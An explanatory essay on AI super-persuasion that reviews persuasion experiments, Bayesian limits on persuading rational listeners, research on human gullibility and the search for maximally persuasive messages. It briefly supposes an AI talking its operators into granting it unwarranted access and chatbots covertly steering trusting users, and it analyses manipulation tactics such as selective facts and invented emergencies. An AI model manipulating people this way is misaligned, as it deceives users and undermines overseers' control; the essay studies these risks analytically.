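# The limits of AI super-persuasion: how far and how fast messages can change beliefs and actions

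## What super-persuasion means and how persuasion is measured

Super-persuasion is the supposed ability of an artificial intelligence to change people's beliefs or actions far more strongly or reliably than the best human persuaders can. The idea draws interest because an AI system with no body or money of its own can still talk, and a great many people now talk to one every day. Those who take the idea seriously worry about elections and fraud, and some also worry that a system could talk its own operators into giving it access it should not have. Skeptics think words have never had that sort of power, whoever is speaking.

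On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI "to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, drew millions of views. Altman added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The following week Fox News noted, in *Artificial intelligence can minimize hackers' damage to critical infrastructure*, that he had not said what those might be. By October 2025 his worry had become more specific. The summary of an interview that month, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, lists among its topics why accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than an intentional takeover.

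Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, takes the opposite view. He has "great confidence" that the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not construct ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. His doubts about AI extend beyond persuasion. When he was a guest on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the host introduced him as sceptical that AI would bring extreme and rapid change.

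The two men barely contradict each other. Altman compares machines with human persuaders and does not mention a limit. Caplan describes a limit on what ten words can persuade one listener to do, when the act is one that almost everybody would resist more than any other. An AI could out-argue every living salesman and debater and still fail Caplan's test. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports that AI systems beat expert humans in text conversation, which partly supports Altman's forecast but has no bearing on Caplan's claim.

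### How strong is "super"?

The possible degrees of persuasive power range from what chatbots can clearly do already to what would amount to remote control of a person.

| Level | What the AI could do | Main ground for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Below human | Win people over to well-supported points that it is explaining, but do worse than a friend or a decent salesman at most other things | Hardly any: current systems do this |
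| Ordinary human | Persuade about as well as a relative who badly wants a favour, or a good car dealer | Much human persuasion is really exchange, and a chatbot has no money, company or status to give |
| Charismatic leader | Draw people into a cause they would not have chosen, to the point where they give their lives over to it | Such leaders may owe more to their moment than to their skill |
| Mass-produced charisma | Do the same with very many people at once, fitting the approach to each | The AI needs access to all those people, and tailoring may add little once it has sorted them into a hundred or so types |
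| Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means an onlooker could not explain | Hypnosis between humans seems to need a willing subject |
| Arbitrary control | Produce any action the body is capable of, given the right words or sounds | The AI would have to know one particular brain in detail and set its state through the eyes and ears |

Super-persuasion in the sense defined above starts at mass-produced charisma, which is also about the last level with any support from human history. Some charismatic leaders have won intense devotion, and mass production adds copies and patience without adding a new kind of influence. The hypnotic level and arbitrary control have no such precedent. The argument for them is that every action a person could take has some brain state that would lead to it, so a clever enough speaker might find the input that produces that state.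 This may be true, but the existence of the state does not show that speech can produce it, and a conversation gives the speaker very little information about the listener's brain. It is reasonable to accept every level up to and including mass-produced charisma and none beyond it. Arbitrary control deserves much more doubt than the hypnotic level, which is at least arguable.

Even charismatic leaders are a weaker precedent than they seem, because their success may have depended more on circumstances than on skill. Rasputin's hold on the Russian court depended on a sick heir and a mother who believed he could heal the boy; at another court he might have had no influence. If skill mattered most, we would expect more politicians to rise to power repeatedly in very different settings, but few have. However, Lenin described in print how a small party should take power years before the war gave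 him his chance, so his success is hard to attribute to luck alone. If circumstances matter most, an AI with a leader's skill would also have to wait for the right ones, though it could wait in many places at once.

The definition has two parts, strength and reliability, and reliability gets less attention than it should. If ten gifted persuaders can each win over one listener in ten, and success with one persuader is independent of success with the others, a listener who meets all ten has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of resisting them all. An AI that could adopt whichever of the ten manners suited each listener would therefore succeed about 65% of the time, without doing anything a human could not do. This estimate depends on independence, and if the same tenth of the population falls for all ten persuaders, the figure stays at 10%. The AI would also have to work out which manner to use,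 ideally before a failed attempt put the listener on guard.

### Talk, money and threats

In everyday speech, a person can be persuaded to do something without changing his mind about whether it is a good idea. For example, a man announces that for one month he will refuse a certain harmless request, whatever anybody tries. Strangers reason with him, flatter him, threaten to do things he would hate, and in the final hours pledge several thousand dollars to charities he supports. He gives in. Most people would say the strangers persuaded him, though they may have changed only the consequences of refusing.

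Argument changes a listener's beliefs by offering reasons and evidence. Deception offers false ones, so it can fail whenever the listener is able to check them. Bribery and blackmail change the consequences of agreeing or refusing, and can leave the person's view of the matter unchanged. Drugs alter the mental state of the person making the judgment.

Many disputes about super-persuasion arise because people count different methods as persuasion. Someone who pictures plain talk that magically produces agreement tends to find the idea absurd, while someone who counts blackmail tends to find it obvious, since a system that could read a person's leaked messages might well find something to use against them. The two can argue for a long time before noticing that they agree about nearly everything.

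Some disagreement remains even after they notice this, because they can still differ over whether the AI's words or something else, such as money, persuaded the person. A credible offer of a million dollars is about as persuasive from a human as from an AI, so if researchers give an AI the money and it buys someone's consent, the result mostly shows the effect of the money. Cost may be the better way to separate the two cases. The thousandth bribe costs about as much as the first, while the thousandth conversation costs a chatbot's owner very little, so words as persuasive as a bribe could sway far more people for the same money.

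Persuasion is not bad in itself. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind, quoted on the University of Birmingham page, gives the example of persuading people to eat better. Broader senses of the word also matter for safety, because a real fraudster will mix argument with lies, money and threats. But controlled experiments are most useful for studying the narrow sense, because researchers cannot blackmail or drug their participants and so mostly measure the effect of words.

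### From a rating to an effect

In this field, a belief is how probable someone thinks a claim is. An attitude is how far someone favours or opposes something, usually measured on a scale from 0 to 100. An action is what the person does. The three can easily conflict. For example, someone can believe that a charity saves lives and favour giving to it, but not donate.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured both attitudes and actions in their experiments. Clark (2026) describes the set-up in *Import AI 462*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. Each participant first rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned the participant, on the spot, to a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. To measure action, the researchers later gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children.

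Random assignment matters because people who choose to talk to an AI differ from people who choose not to. They may be younger, more curious, or readier to change their minds, and any of these traits would produce a difference in results that the conversation did not cause. If chance alone decides who talks to whom, the groups are alike on average in every respect, including traits nobody measured. Any later difference between the groups is then due to either the conversation or chance, and the differences due to chance tend to shrink as the groups get larger.

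People's answers drift when a researcher asks the same question twice, because they have had time to think or they guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Researchers use a control group to measure this drift. Suppose that people rate a policy at 50, talk to an AI that argues for it, and then rate it at 56. The control group chats with an AI for the same length of time about something neutral, such as a hobby. If that group goes from 50 to 52, then 2 of the 6 points would have appeared anyway. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups at the end, 56 minus 52, which is 4 points.

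A trial that compares an AI with a human persuader measures only the difference between their effects. The gap would be 5 points if the AI's effect were 20 points and the human's 15, but also if the effects were 6 and 1. Distinguishing these cases requires a control group with no persuader.

An effect of 10 points is also easy to misread as 10% of people changing their minds. How many people switch sides depends heavily on where they started. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 still opposes the policy, while someone who moves from 45 to 55 has switched to supporting it.

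### What an average hides

The same average persuasive effect can come from very different changes in individuals. If a hundred people all rate a proposal at 0 out of 100 and an AI raises their average rating to 14, all of them may have moved to 14, or fourteen may have moved to 100 while the other eighty-six did not move. Among people who start nearer the middle, an average effect of 14 points could also mean that half moved 40 points towards the proposal and half moved 12 points away from it.

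The difference between these patterns may matter little to a campaigner who wants to raise general support slightly, but it matters to anyone who needs to persuade one particular person. Suppose one of the hundred people who start at 0 is a bank clerk who would have to reach 90 before approving an improper transfer. If everyone moves 14 points, the clerk ends up at 14 and doesn't approve it, and neither would any other clerk who started at 0. If one person in seven converts completely, a fraudster with access to a single clerk will probably fail, but a fraudster who can try ten has a nearly four in five chance of finding at least one who will approve the transfer.

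Even careful reporting can't show how much the persuasive conversation changed each person's rating. The effect on a person is Y1 − Y0, where Y1 is the rating they would give after the persuasive conversation and Y0 is the rating they would give after the neutral chat. But each participant has only one of the two conversations, so no one can observe both ratings for the same person at the same moment. Random assignment lets a researcher estimate the average of Y1 − Y0 over the whole group, but not the difference for each person.

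To narrow down the possibilities, researchers can check whether answers cluster at both ends of the scale, as they would if a few people were completely converted but not if everyone shifted equally. Splitting a result into parts is also more informative than the mean alone. According to Clark, the AI in the donation experiment raised both the share of people who gave and the average gift among those who gave. The same researchers could show debaters how far each past conversation had shifted the listener's rating. But that shift includes any change that would have happened without persuasion, which researchers can't subtract for a single listener. Even a large, well-measured average effect is therefore weak evidence about whether a particular person can be persuaded.

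### Three claims to keep apart

The modest claim is that AI persuades people on average. Showing this requires random assignment, a control group and enough participants, but even an effect of 2 or 3 points would support it.

Whether AI persuades better than human experts depends on who the experts are, how much they had to gain from winning, and whether the two competed in writing or face to face. AI can outperform experts even when both have only small effects on people's beliefs or actions.

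No average could establish the claim that AI can move any chosen person to any chosen end. A proper test would name the person and the act in advance, pick an act that the person had firmly decided against, and count the failures. A single failure that no further effort could reverse would refute the claim. Caplan is very likely right that the claim is false as it stands, but a persuader can fall far short of it and still be dangerous. An AI that could get one in three chosen people to do something seriously against their interests would fail the test most of the time, but it would still be far more persuasive than any known human can be on demand.

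## What words can carry and what a listener will accept

How far a message can move someone depends on what that person already believed. A text that reads "your brother has had an accident" will alarm a woman whose brother is driving home through snow, but only puzzle a woman who has no brother. Probability theory quantifies this dependence. For listeners who reason well and know whom they are dealing with, it also gives a limit on persuasion that holds however clever the speaker is. How closely real people resemble such listeners is much harder to settle, and a good part of the dispute about super-persuasion depends on the answer.

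### What it takes to change a mind

The standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in the form that uses odds. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and a probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The prior is how probable the listener thinks the claim is before the message, and the posterior is how probable she thinks it is afterwards. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Moving her from odds of 1 to 99 (a probability of 1%) to even odds takes a ratio of 99, which means the evidence must be 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Reaching 90% from the same start takes a ratio of 891.

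In a conversation, the evidence is that the speaker said these words, which is often weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a man phones and says he works for your bank's fraud department. A thief would be about as likely to say that as a real employee, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 and your opinion of him should hardly change. Then he reads out your last three purchases. If a real employee could always do this and a thief could do it one time in 20, the ratio is 20. If you first thought there was a 1% chance he was real, you should now think it's about 17%. To bring you to 50% with a single piece of evidence, he would need something that a real employee could always provide and a thief could provide at most once in 99 tries.

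Small pieces of evidence can combine into strong evidence because the likelihood ratios of independent facts multiply. Four such facts, each three times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false, give a combined ratio of 81, and a fifth raises it to 243. A long conversation can therefore give a listener much stronger evidence than a slogan can, provided the speaker has the facts and they are independent. If an AI can defend false claims as smoothly as true ones, a smooth defence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so a listener who knows this should give the smoothness no weight.

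### A prosecutor who chooses the tests

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a speaker can gain a surprising amount from a listener who applies Bayes' rule perfectly and knows he is trying to steer her. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor can choose which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report all the results.

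The judge acquits everybody if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30% who are guilty if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. The judge knows that a defendant in this group is as likely to be guilty as not, so she convicts all 60, even though she also knows that 70 of the 100 defendants are innocent.

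She reasons correctly, but the investigation doesn't make her verdicts any more accurate. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right 70 times in 100. Now she is right about the 40 innocent people she acquits and the 30 guilty people she convicts, which is also 70. The prosecutor gets all the benefit by telling her no more than he needed to. His success is fragile, though, because each person she convicts is only 50% likely to be guilty. One more piece of evidence in the defendant's favour, from any source the prosecutor doesn't control, would change the verdict.

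Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the same tactic in car sales. A salesman may do well to admit that certain people should not buy a given car, because the admission makes his advice more credible to everyone else. A chatbot could benefit in the same way by conceding a few points before arguing for the one that matters.

### The ceiling

The prosecutor's 60% is an example of a general limit. A listener who reasons properly can't expect, on average, to be more convinced after a message than she is now, because if she did she should already have changed her mind. The posteriors that she might end up with, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is, must therefore average out to her prior. Let p be the chance that the message brings her belief to some threshold t or higher. Those cases add at least p × t to the average, and the other cases can't add less than zero, so p × t can't be larger than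 the prior. In other words:

chance of reaching t ≤ prior ÷ t

In the courtroom this is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%, so no prosecutor could do better than the one in the example.

The chance in this formula is an average over everything the listener thinks possible, including the possibility that the claim is true. Anyone worried about manipulation will care more about false claims, and for those the limit is tighter. Let a be the chance of reaching the threshold if the claim is true and b the chance if it is false. When the listener reaches the threshold, her odds have gone up by a factor of a ÷ b, and they must now be at least t ÷ (1 − t). Since a can't be more than 1, it follows that:

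chance of reaching t when the claim is false ≤ [prior ÷ (1 − prior)] ÷ [t ÷ (1 − t)]

For the judge, this is 3/7, the share of innocent defendants she convicts. The ceiling falls quickly as the claim becomes less plausible or the listener needs to be surer.

| Prior | Belief needed | Highest chance of success, on average | Highest chance if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 43% |
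| 30% | 90% | 33% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 90% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 90% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

A true claim can do much better, because the derivation doesn't require a to be below 1. The prosecutor gets every guilty defendant convicted. A doctor with clear scans can convince nearly any patient of a diagnosis the patient had given a 1% chance. An AI that argues for the truth is limited only by the available evidence and the listener's patience. This makes persuasion experiments harder to interpret, because an AI that changes people's minds a lot may do so partly because it is right.

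Talking for longer does not raise the bound. Even if a persuader keeps talking until the listener's belief reaches the threshold and then stops, the bound still applies, because the whole conversation counts as one long message. Talking to more people, however, can increase the number who are persuaded. If a million listeners each give a false claim a 1% chance of being true, a persuader could in principle bring roughly 10,000 of them to 50%, even if all of them reason perfectly.

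The persuader can also look for an act that requires less belief. How sure people need to be before they act depends on how much they would lose by acting on a false claim or ignoring a true one. A parent who hears that her child's school is on fire will probably set off at a 5% chance that it's true, because an unnecessary trip does little harm. With a prior of 1%, the ceiling for such a false alarm is about 19%, against 1% for an act that she would take only at 50%. Fraudsters tend to invent emergencies, which fits this pattern. Caplan's test is at the other extreme, where almost no belief that ten words could produce would be enough.

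A persuader who plans as the prosecutor does must know both the listener's prior and her threshold. If he aims to make the judge exactly 50% sure of guilt and she needs to be 60% sure, she acquits everybody. If he had known her threshold, he could have designed a stricter investigation and won half the cases. Robertson works through a version in which the judge especially dislikes convicting the innocent, and finds that the prosecutor's advantage depends on knowing precisely how much she dislikes it. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who does not know the judge's prior. An AI that learned a person's views over months of conversation would have less trouble with this than a stranger.

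If the judge's prior doubles but stays below her threshold, the prosecutor's chances double too. Once her prior is above the threshold, he has nothing left to gain. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) tested whether persuasion achieves most at intermediate priors by having some language models try to persuade others. It found that the listening model's prior strongly affected the outcome, though human listeners may behave differently.

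### Speakers who are free to lie

No law requires most persuaders to report their results honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other rules for the conversation, including rules that allow lying, let the speaker gain more than the prosecutor's rules do. A listener who knows that the speaker may be lying gives his words less weight, and her possible posteriors must still average to her prior. The ceiling therefore applies to liars too, and they usually end up well below it.

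*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a speaker can communicate when his interests differ from the listener's. The speaker knows more than the listener and can say anything without penalty, and the listener then makes a decision that affects them both. Suppose an adviser knows how much a client should spend each month on insurance, with every amount from £0 to £100 equally likely, and he wants her to spend £10 more than the right amount. If she took his figures at face value, he would add £10. Knowing this, she would subtract £10, so he would add £20. She would then subtract more, and so on, so he cannot credibly tell her an exact figure.

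A vaguer message can still work. The adviser says "a little" if the right amount is below £30 and "a lot" if it is above, and she spends the middle of the range he indicates, £15 or £65. When the right amount is exactly £30, he would like her to spend £40, which is equally far from both, so he has no reason to misstate which side of £30 the right amount is on. If he wanted her to overspend by only £2, five different messages could work. If he wanted her to overspend by £25 or more, none could, and she would do best to ignore him.

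Crawford and Sobel show that this pattern is general. The speaker reveals only a rough range, and when speaker and listener settle on the most informative arrangement, closer interests let more information through. The adviser's eloquence makes no difference, because his incentives cause the problem. Customers who know that a chatbot is meant to sell to them will discount a brilliant one's claims as much as a dull one's. Speakers can avoid this by offering something the listener can check, or by having a reputation that they would lose if she caught them lying.

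Sometimes listeners don't know whether a message is honest. *Persuasion via weak institutions* considers a firm that reads a central bank's report without knowing whether the country's leader has influenced it. Such suspicion can have sudden effects. In the courtroom example, the judge may suspect that the prosecutor wrote the lab report himself. If she puts the chance of this at 3/7 or less, he can still win 60% of cases by ordering stricter tests for the reports he doesn't write. Above 3/7, no report can convince her, so he wins no cases.

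### When the listener is wrong about the speaker

All of these limits depend on the listener knowing the speaker's strategy. Suppose the judge thinks the investigation implicates 5% of innocent defendants, but the prosecutor has rigged it to implicate everyone. Each time she hears the result, her belief in guilt rises from 30% to about 90%, and she convicts all 100 defendants. She applies Bayes' rule correctly, but the averages in the proof are calculated from what she believes about the prosecutor's strategy. If she is wrong about it, the proof does not limit how often he can fool her.

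A speaker can greatly change a listener's belief using only true facts. Suppose ten facts support a claim and ten count against it, and each is twice as likely to occur if the side it supports is right. Hearing all twenty would leave the listener's belief unchanged. If she hears only the ten favourable facts and takes them for a fair sample, the likelihood ratio is 2^10, or 1,024, and her belief in the claim rises from 1% to 91%. A warier listener would ask how likely a determined speaker would be to find ten such facts even if the claim were false. If that is almost certain, she should barely change her belief. Finding a persuasive set of facts also takes effort, and *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) analyses how much computation it requires.

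An AI could exploit this gap more easily than a human salesman, because people know what salesmen want. Users who treat a chatbot as a neutral reference work will assume its facts are a fair sample, and will have no reason to discount them as they would facts from an adviser with a stake in the decision. If the chatbot's owner has instructed it to favour a product or a party, the ceiling no longer protects those users.

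### New explanations for known facts

A persuader can also offer a new interpretation of facts the listener already knows. When an estate agent tells a couple that prices in the area are high because of the schools, they may already know the prices and have seen the schools, so the agent adds only the connection. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) presents a theory of this kind of persuasion, in which listeners adopt whichever explanation makes the known facts least surprising.

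Their main example is an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to estimate the chance that the sixth will succeed. She starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and assumes that one rate applies to all the companies, which gives her an estimate of 57%. Then somebody who wants her to invest tells her that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. Her estimate rises to 80%.

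The new story also does better than the old one on the investor's own test. If a single success rate applied throughout, the chance of two failures followed by three successes would be 1.7%. If the rate changed after the second company, the chance would be 8.3%, about five times as high. The investor therefore prefers the new story, although in the example the old one is true. She makes no allowance for the persuader having chosen the dividing line after seeing the results.

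Persuasion of this sort has a ceiling as well. By Bayes' rule, the posterior under the new story is the prior, times the chance of the facts if the claim is true, divided by the overall chance of the facts under that story. The chance of the facts if the claim is true can't be more than 1. The overall chance of the facts has to be at least as high as it was under the listener's old story, or she would not switch. Hence:

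posterior ≤ prior ÷ how likely the listener already found the facts

Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with an investor called Pat, who thinks that 20% of actively managed funds are good and will invest in a fund if he is at least 50% sure it is good. The fund he is considering has had a high return, which he believes had a 35% chance of happening. A broker can make him at most 0.20 ÷ 0.35, or 57%, sure that the fund is good, which is enough for him to invest. She can't convince him that a high return proves a fund is good, because high returns would then be as rare as good funds, and he knows they are more common than that. If Pat thought that only 10% of funds were good, no explanation of the return could make him 50% sure of this one. Similarly, nobody can convince a basketball fan that one successful free throw marks the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws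 all the time.

Surprising facts are therefore the most useful ones to a persuader. If Pat's fund had made a very high return, an outcome he gave only a 7% chance, the broker could convince him completely. A long, messy record also helps the persuader, because it offers more points at which to claim that things changed. Facts that allow only one reading help the listener, and enough of them rule out any misleading story. An AI used to mislead people would do best with markets, medical symptoms and other people's motives, where information is plentiful but mostly ambiguous.

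Adding a truthful speaker does not solve the problem, because the listener in the example has the true explanation available and accepts a different one. Adding more persuaders tends to keep her close to her prior, whether or not the prior was right. Each persuader has to offer an explanation that fits the past better than rival explanations do, and the best-fitting explanations make the past look inevitable, so she learns little from it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also find that a persuader with several listeners does better with private messages that suit each one than with a single public message, and a chatbot normally talks to each person privately.

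The theory assumes that listeners can judge explanations but can't invent them. It also assumes that they don't discount an explanation when the person offering it has something to gain. The second assumption is harsh, but Schwartzstein and Sunderam cite several studies in which people didn't allow enough for a speaker's incentives, and they report that their main results still hold if listeners expect a biased speaker's explanation to fit the facts better. Real people probably fall somewhere between Pat and the judge. A listener who asked a second AI for three other explanations of the same facts would be much closer to the judge.

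### Are people gullible?

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the Jean Nicod Institute in Paris, thinks that people are much more careful listeners than scholars have usually supposed. His case starts from an evolutionary argument in *Epistemic vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), a paper he co-wrote. Humans depend heavily on what others tell them, so they constantly risk being misled. If listeners regularly lost by listening, they would do better to stop, and speakers would then gain nothing by talking. Since people still talk and listen, they presumably have ways to keep the risk down.

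*How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews the psychological evidence for these defences. People compare a message with what they already believe, trust sources more when they seem competent and well-meaning, and weigh the arguments. Even small children do some of this. The defences are rough versions of what a Bayesian listener would do, since comparing a message with existing beliefs takes the prior into account, and asking whether the speaker means well is a first step in inferring the speaker's strategy.

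Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* adds evidence from history and re-examines some famous supposed proofs of human credulity, including Nazi propaganda, belief in a flat earth, and Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers followed orders to give another person what they took to be electric shocks. Mercier argues that propaganda works mostly when it agrees with what its audience already thinks. Reviewing the book, Harkness (2020) calls the research convincing and notes that most of the evidence is not new, with some of it decades old. If Mercier is right, the main obstacle to mass persuasion is the audience's existing opinions, which a better speaker can't easily remove.

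Mercier acknowledges that people's defences against deception sometimes fail. They accept false confessions, pass on wild rumours and buy quack remedies, and he treats these as bugs in a system that otherwise works well. But almost any successful deception can be explained away as a bug. To test his view, one would have to say in advance which situations produce bugs and then check whether people are hard to fool everywhere else.

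His critics need not believe that people are gullible. *Book Review*, on the anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict, agrees that scholars have greatly exaggerated gullibility, but finds his further claim, that vigilance makes deception fairly rare and unsuccessful, much less persuasive. The two claims are separate because even if people are hard to fool on average, a patient deceiver can still profit by targeting the few who are easy to fool, or by waiting until other people have a bad day.

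Defences that evolved among human speakers may also work less well against machines. Checking a message against existing beliefs helps little when the subject is new to the listener, and in experiments people have often failed to notice an AI's inaccurate claims. Some of the usual signs of goodwill have also become less reliable. When a person writes a careful 600-word answer to a stranger's question, the effort suggests that they care. A chatbot can write the same answer with almost no effort, including for a fraudster, so a reader who still feels grateful is relying on a weak sign of goodwill. People may learn to correct for this, as they learned to ignore junk mail. Mercier's evidence makes some correction likely but doesn't show how quickly it will happen.

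### Distrusting every argument

Listeners can also be too vigilant. Wei Dai, who writes about risks from AI, has imagined a system that takes any conclusion and any audience and produces the arguments most likely to convince that audience. He suggests that once such systems are common, nobody could join a discussion without risking their values. One reply was that most people may already live in a world like this, in which case it would be sensible for them to ignore clever arguments from strangers and instead judge whether the speaker seems friendly, using signs of group membership that are hard to fake.

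Bayes' rule partly supports them. Suppose that people can find a convincing argument for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Hearing a convincing argument then triples the odds that a claim is true. If an AI can produce one for 99% of claims, whether true or false, hearing one from it leaves the odds unchanged. Super-persuasion of this kind would partly defeat itself, since the better the AI became at arguing for any claim, the less an informed listener would need to care what it argued. The exception is an argument that the listener can check for herself, such as a mathematical proof that she can follow step by step, because its value doesn't depend on the honesty of its source.

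Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve along with them. He thought public reasoning would get somewhat worse without collapsing, though he did not rule out a more extreme outcome. He also doubted that true claims would prevail if every side had the same tools, because they had not prevailed after two decades of the internet.

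General distrust would probably protect people from many false claims, but someone who ignores all arguments from strangers will also ignore a true warning about a contaminated water supply. If people trust only those who seem to belong to their own group, a persuader has a strong incentive to imitate a member. Imitation might be easier than argument for an AI that has read ten years of the group's messages.

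## Searching for the most persuasive message

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, the user trevor1 claimed that some combination of about 50 to 200 words would convince more than 30% of people that the welfare of wild animals is really important. Few people see suffering in nature as a problem to solve, so this would be a big change of view from a very short text. trevor1 wrote that a superintelligence could write it, and that somebody on the forum might manage it in a couple of hours.

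The readers who replied were doubtful. One wrote that 50 to 100 words is only a couple of tweets, and that the most influential tweets are probably already close to the limit for a message sent to everyone. The same reader thought a superintelligence could do far more with a separate text for each person, and could imagine such texts driving people to suicide, which Caplan says ten words could never do to him. Another reader accepted this only for highly suggestible people, arguing that a computer has limited time to search the many possible combinations of words and has to rely on an imperfect model of the target. This reader thought it could surely sell them a $50 product, but could not talk them into violence against a loved one. A third reader objected to the word "convinces", because ticking a box on a survey straight after reading is not the same as being convinced, and 50 to 200 words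 leave little room for a complex idea and the evidence for it.

trevor1 was persuaded by the argument that millions of people already compete to write persuasive short messages, so a new cause struggles to get noticed. But trevor1 conceded more than this argument required, because competition makes it hard to get a text read, whereas the original claim was about the text's effect on its readers. Competition does suggest that people have already found many of the best short messages, but they have mostly looked for messages that spread, and very few have tried to make strangers care about wild animals.

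### Whether a message exists and whether anyone can find it

A person's solution space is the set of messages that would produce the desired change in them. Caplan in effect claims that his own contains no ten-word message that would get him to do one particular act. The claim on the forum is that at least one text would produce the desired change in 30% of people.

If a writer had only ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10^50 possible texts of 50 words. A computer that had read a trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered about one in 200 billion billion. Having so many candidates seems to favour the forum claim, but it doesn't show that any of them works, just as it doesn't show that any of them could boil a kettle.

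Even if each person in a crowd is easy to persuade, there may be no single text that persuades many of them. Suppose that one text in a thousand would convince any given person, and that the texts that convince one person are unrelated to those that convince another. Each person would then be convinced by 10^47 of the 10^50 texts, but the chance that a particular text convinces at least 30 people out of 100 would be about 3 × 10^-65, so we should not expect any of the texts to do it. Real people share a language and many of their values, so the texts that convince them overlap. This overlap makes it easier to find a single text that works on many people, but it also reduces the benefit of writing to each person separately. It is therefore hard to believe both that mass messages are nearly as good as they can get because people are so different, and that one text could win over a third of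 the public.

If a message does exist, the cost of finding it depends on how rare it is. When a share q of the candidates works, the chance that N random candidates include at least one that works is:

1 − (1 − q)^N

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies this formula to systems that generate many answers to a question and keep the best. If 10% of answers are right, 50 attempts will include at least one right answer 99.5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of success, a searcher needs about 3 ÷ q attempts, which is 3,000 if one message in a thousand works and 3 billion if one in a billion does. If no message works, the search can't succeed, and the searcher can't easily tell this from bad luck. After 3,000 failures, the searcher has good evidence that fewer than one candidate in a thousand works, but can't conclude that none does.

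The difficulty of finding a persuasive message depends on the share of persuasive messages among the candidates the searcher considers. A language model writes the sort of thing that people write rather than drawing words at random, so one draft in a hundred might work even if only one possible text in 10^30 does. But it will rarely propose a text unlike anything people write, so if only such texts would work, it may never find one.

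Feedback can make a search much faster. A thief who tries every combination of a four-digit lock may need 10,000 attempts. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, he needs at most 40, because he can solve one wheel at a time. Similarly, a listener who says "I'd agree, but I can't afford it" reveals which objection remains, which a persuader can't learn from a stranger who scrolls past a post. This is a good reason to expect more from conversation than from a fixed text, and trevor1 came to prefer in-person conversation for its continuous feedback. But feedback helps this way only if it shows partial progress. If a bank clerk refuses every request in the same words, a fraudster can't tell whether he is getting closer.

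### The best of many drafts

Most messages move the average reader partway, some a little further than others, so a persuader who can't find a perfect message may still find a better one. The simplest way to find one is best-of-k selection. The AI writes k drafts, a scoring model predicts how persuasive each will be, and the AI sends the highest-scoring draft. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this needs no extra training of the AI that writes the drafts, so almost any language model can use it.

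If the effects of the drafts follow a bell curve, and so do the scorer's errors, the expected gain over a randomly chosen draft is:

gain = accuracy × spread × expected maximum

Accuracy here is the correlation between the predicted and the true effects, which is 0 for a scorer that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The spread is the standard deviation of the true effects, which is roughly how far a typical draft lies from the average. The expected maximum is how many standard deviations above the average the best of N random draws will be. For a spread of 2 points, the formula gives these gains:

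| Drafts | Expected maximum | Gain in points, accuracy 0.1 | Gain in points, accuracy 0.5 | Gain in points, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 9.7 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 | 1.2 | 6.1 | 12.2 |

The returns to more drafts fall off quickly. Going from a million drafts to a billion increases the gain by only about a quarter, which supports the view that the best tweets were already near the limit. Scoring the drafts more accurately helps much more. A perfect scorer with 12 drafts does as well as a scorer of accuracy 0.5 with 1,000. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for this method no scorer can beat one that ranks every draft correctly. This isn't true of reinforcement learning, where the AI trains on the scores and a less accurate scorer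 sometimes produces a better result.

The bell curve is an assumption, and estimates of what a large search could find depend heavily on it. Under a bell curve with a spread of 2 points, a draft that is 20 points better than average practically never occurs. Suppose instead that one draft in 1,000 is that good, perhaps because it uses an argument that most people have never heard and can't answer. A set of 12 drafts would then have about a 1% chance of including such a message, while a set of 3,000 would have a 95% chance. Small experiments would badly underestimate what a large search could do, because they would rarely include any of these exceptional messages.

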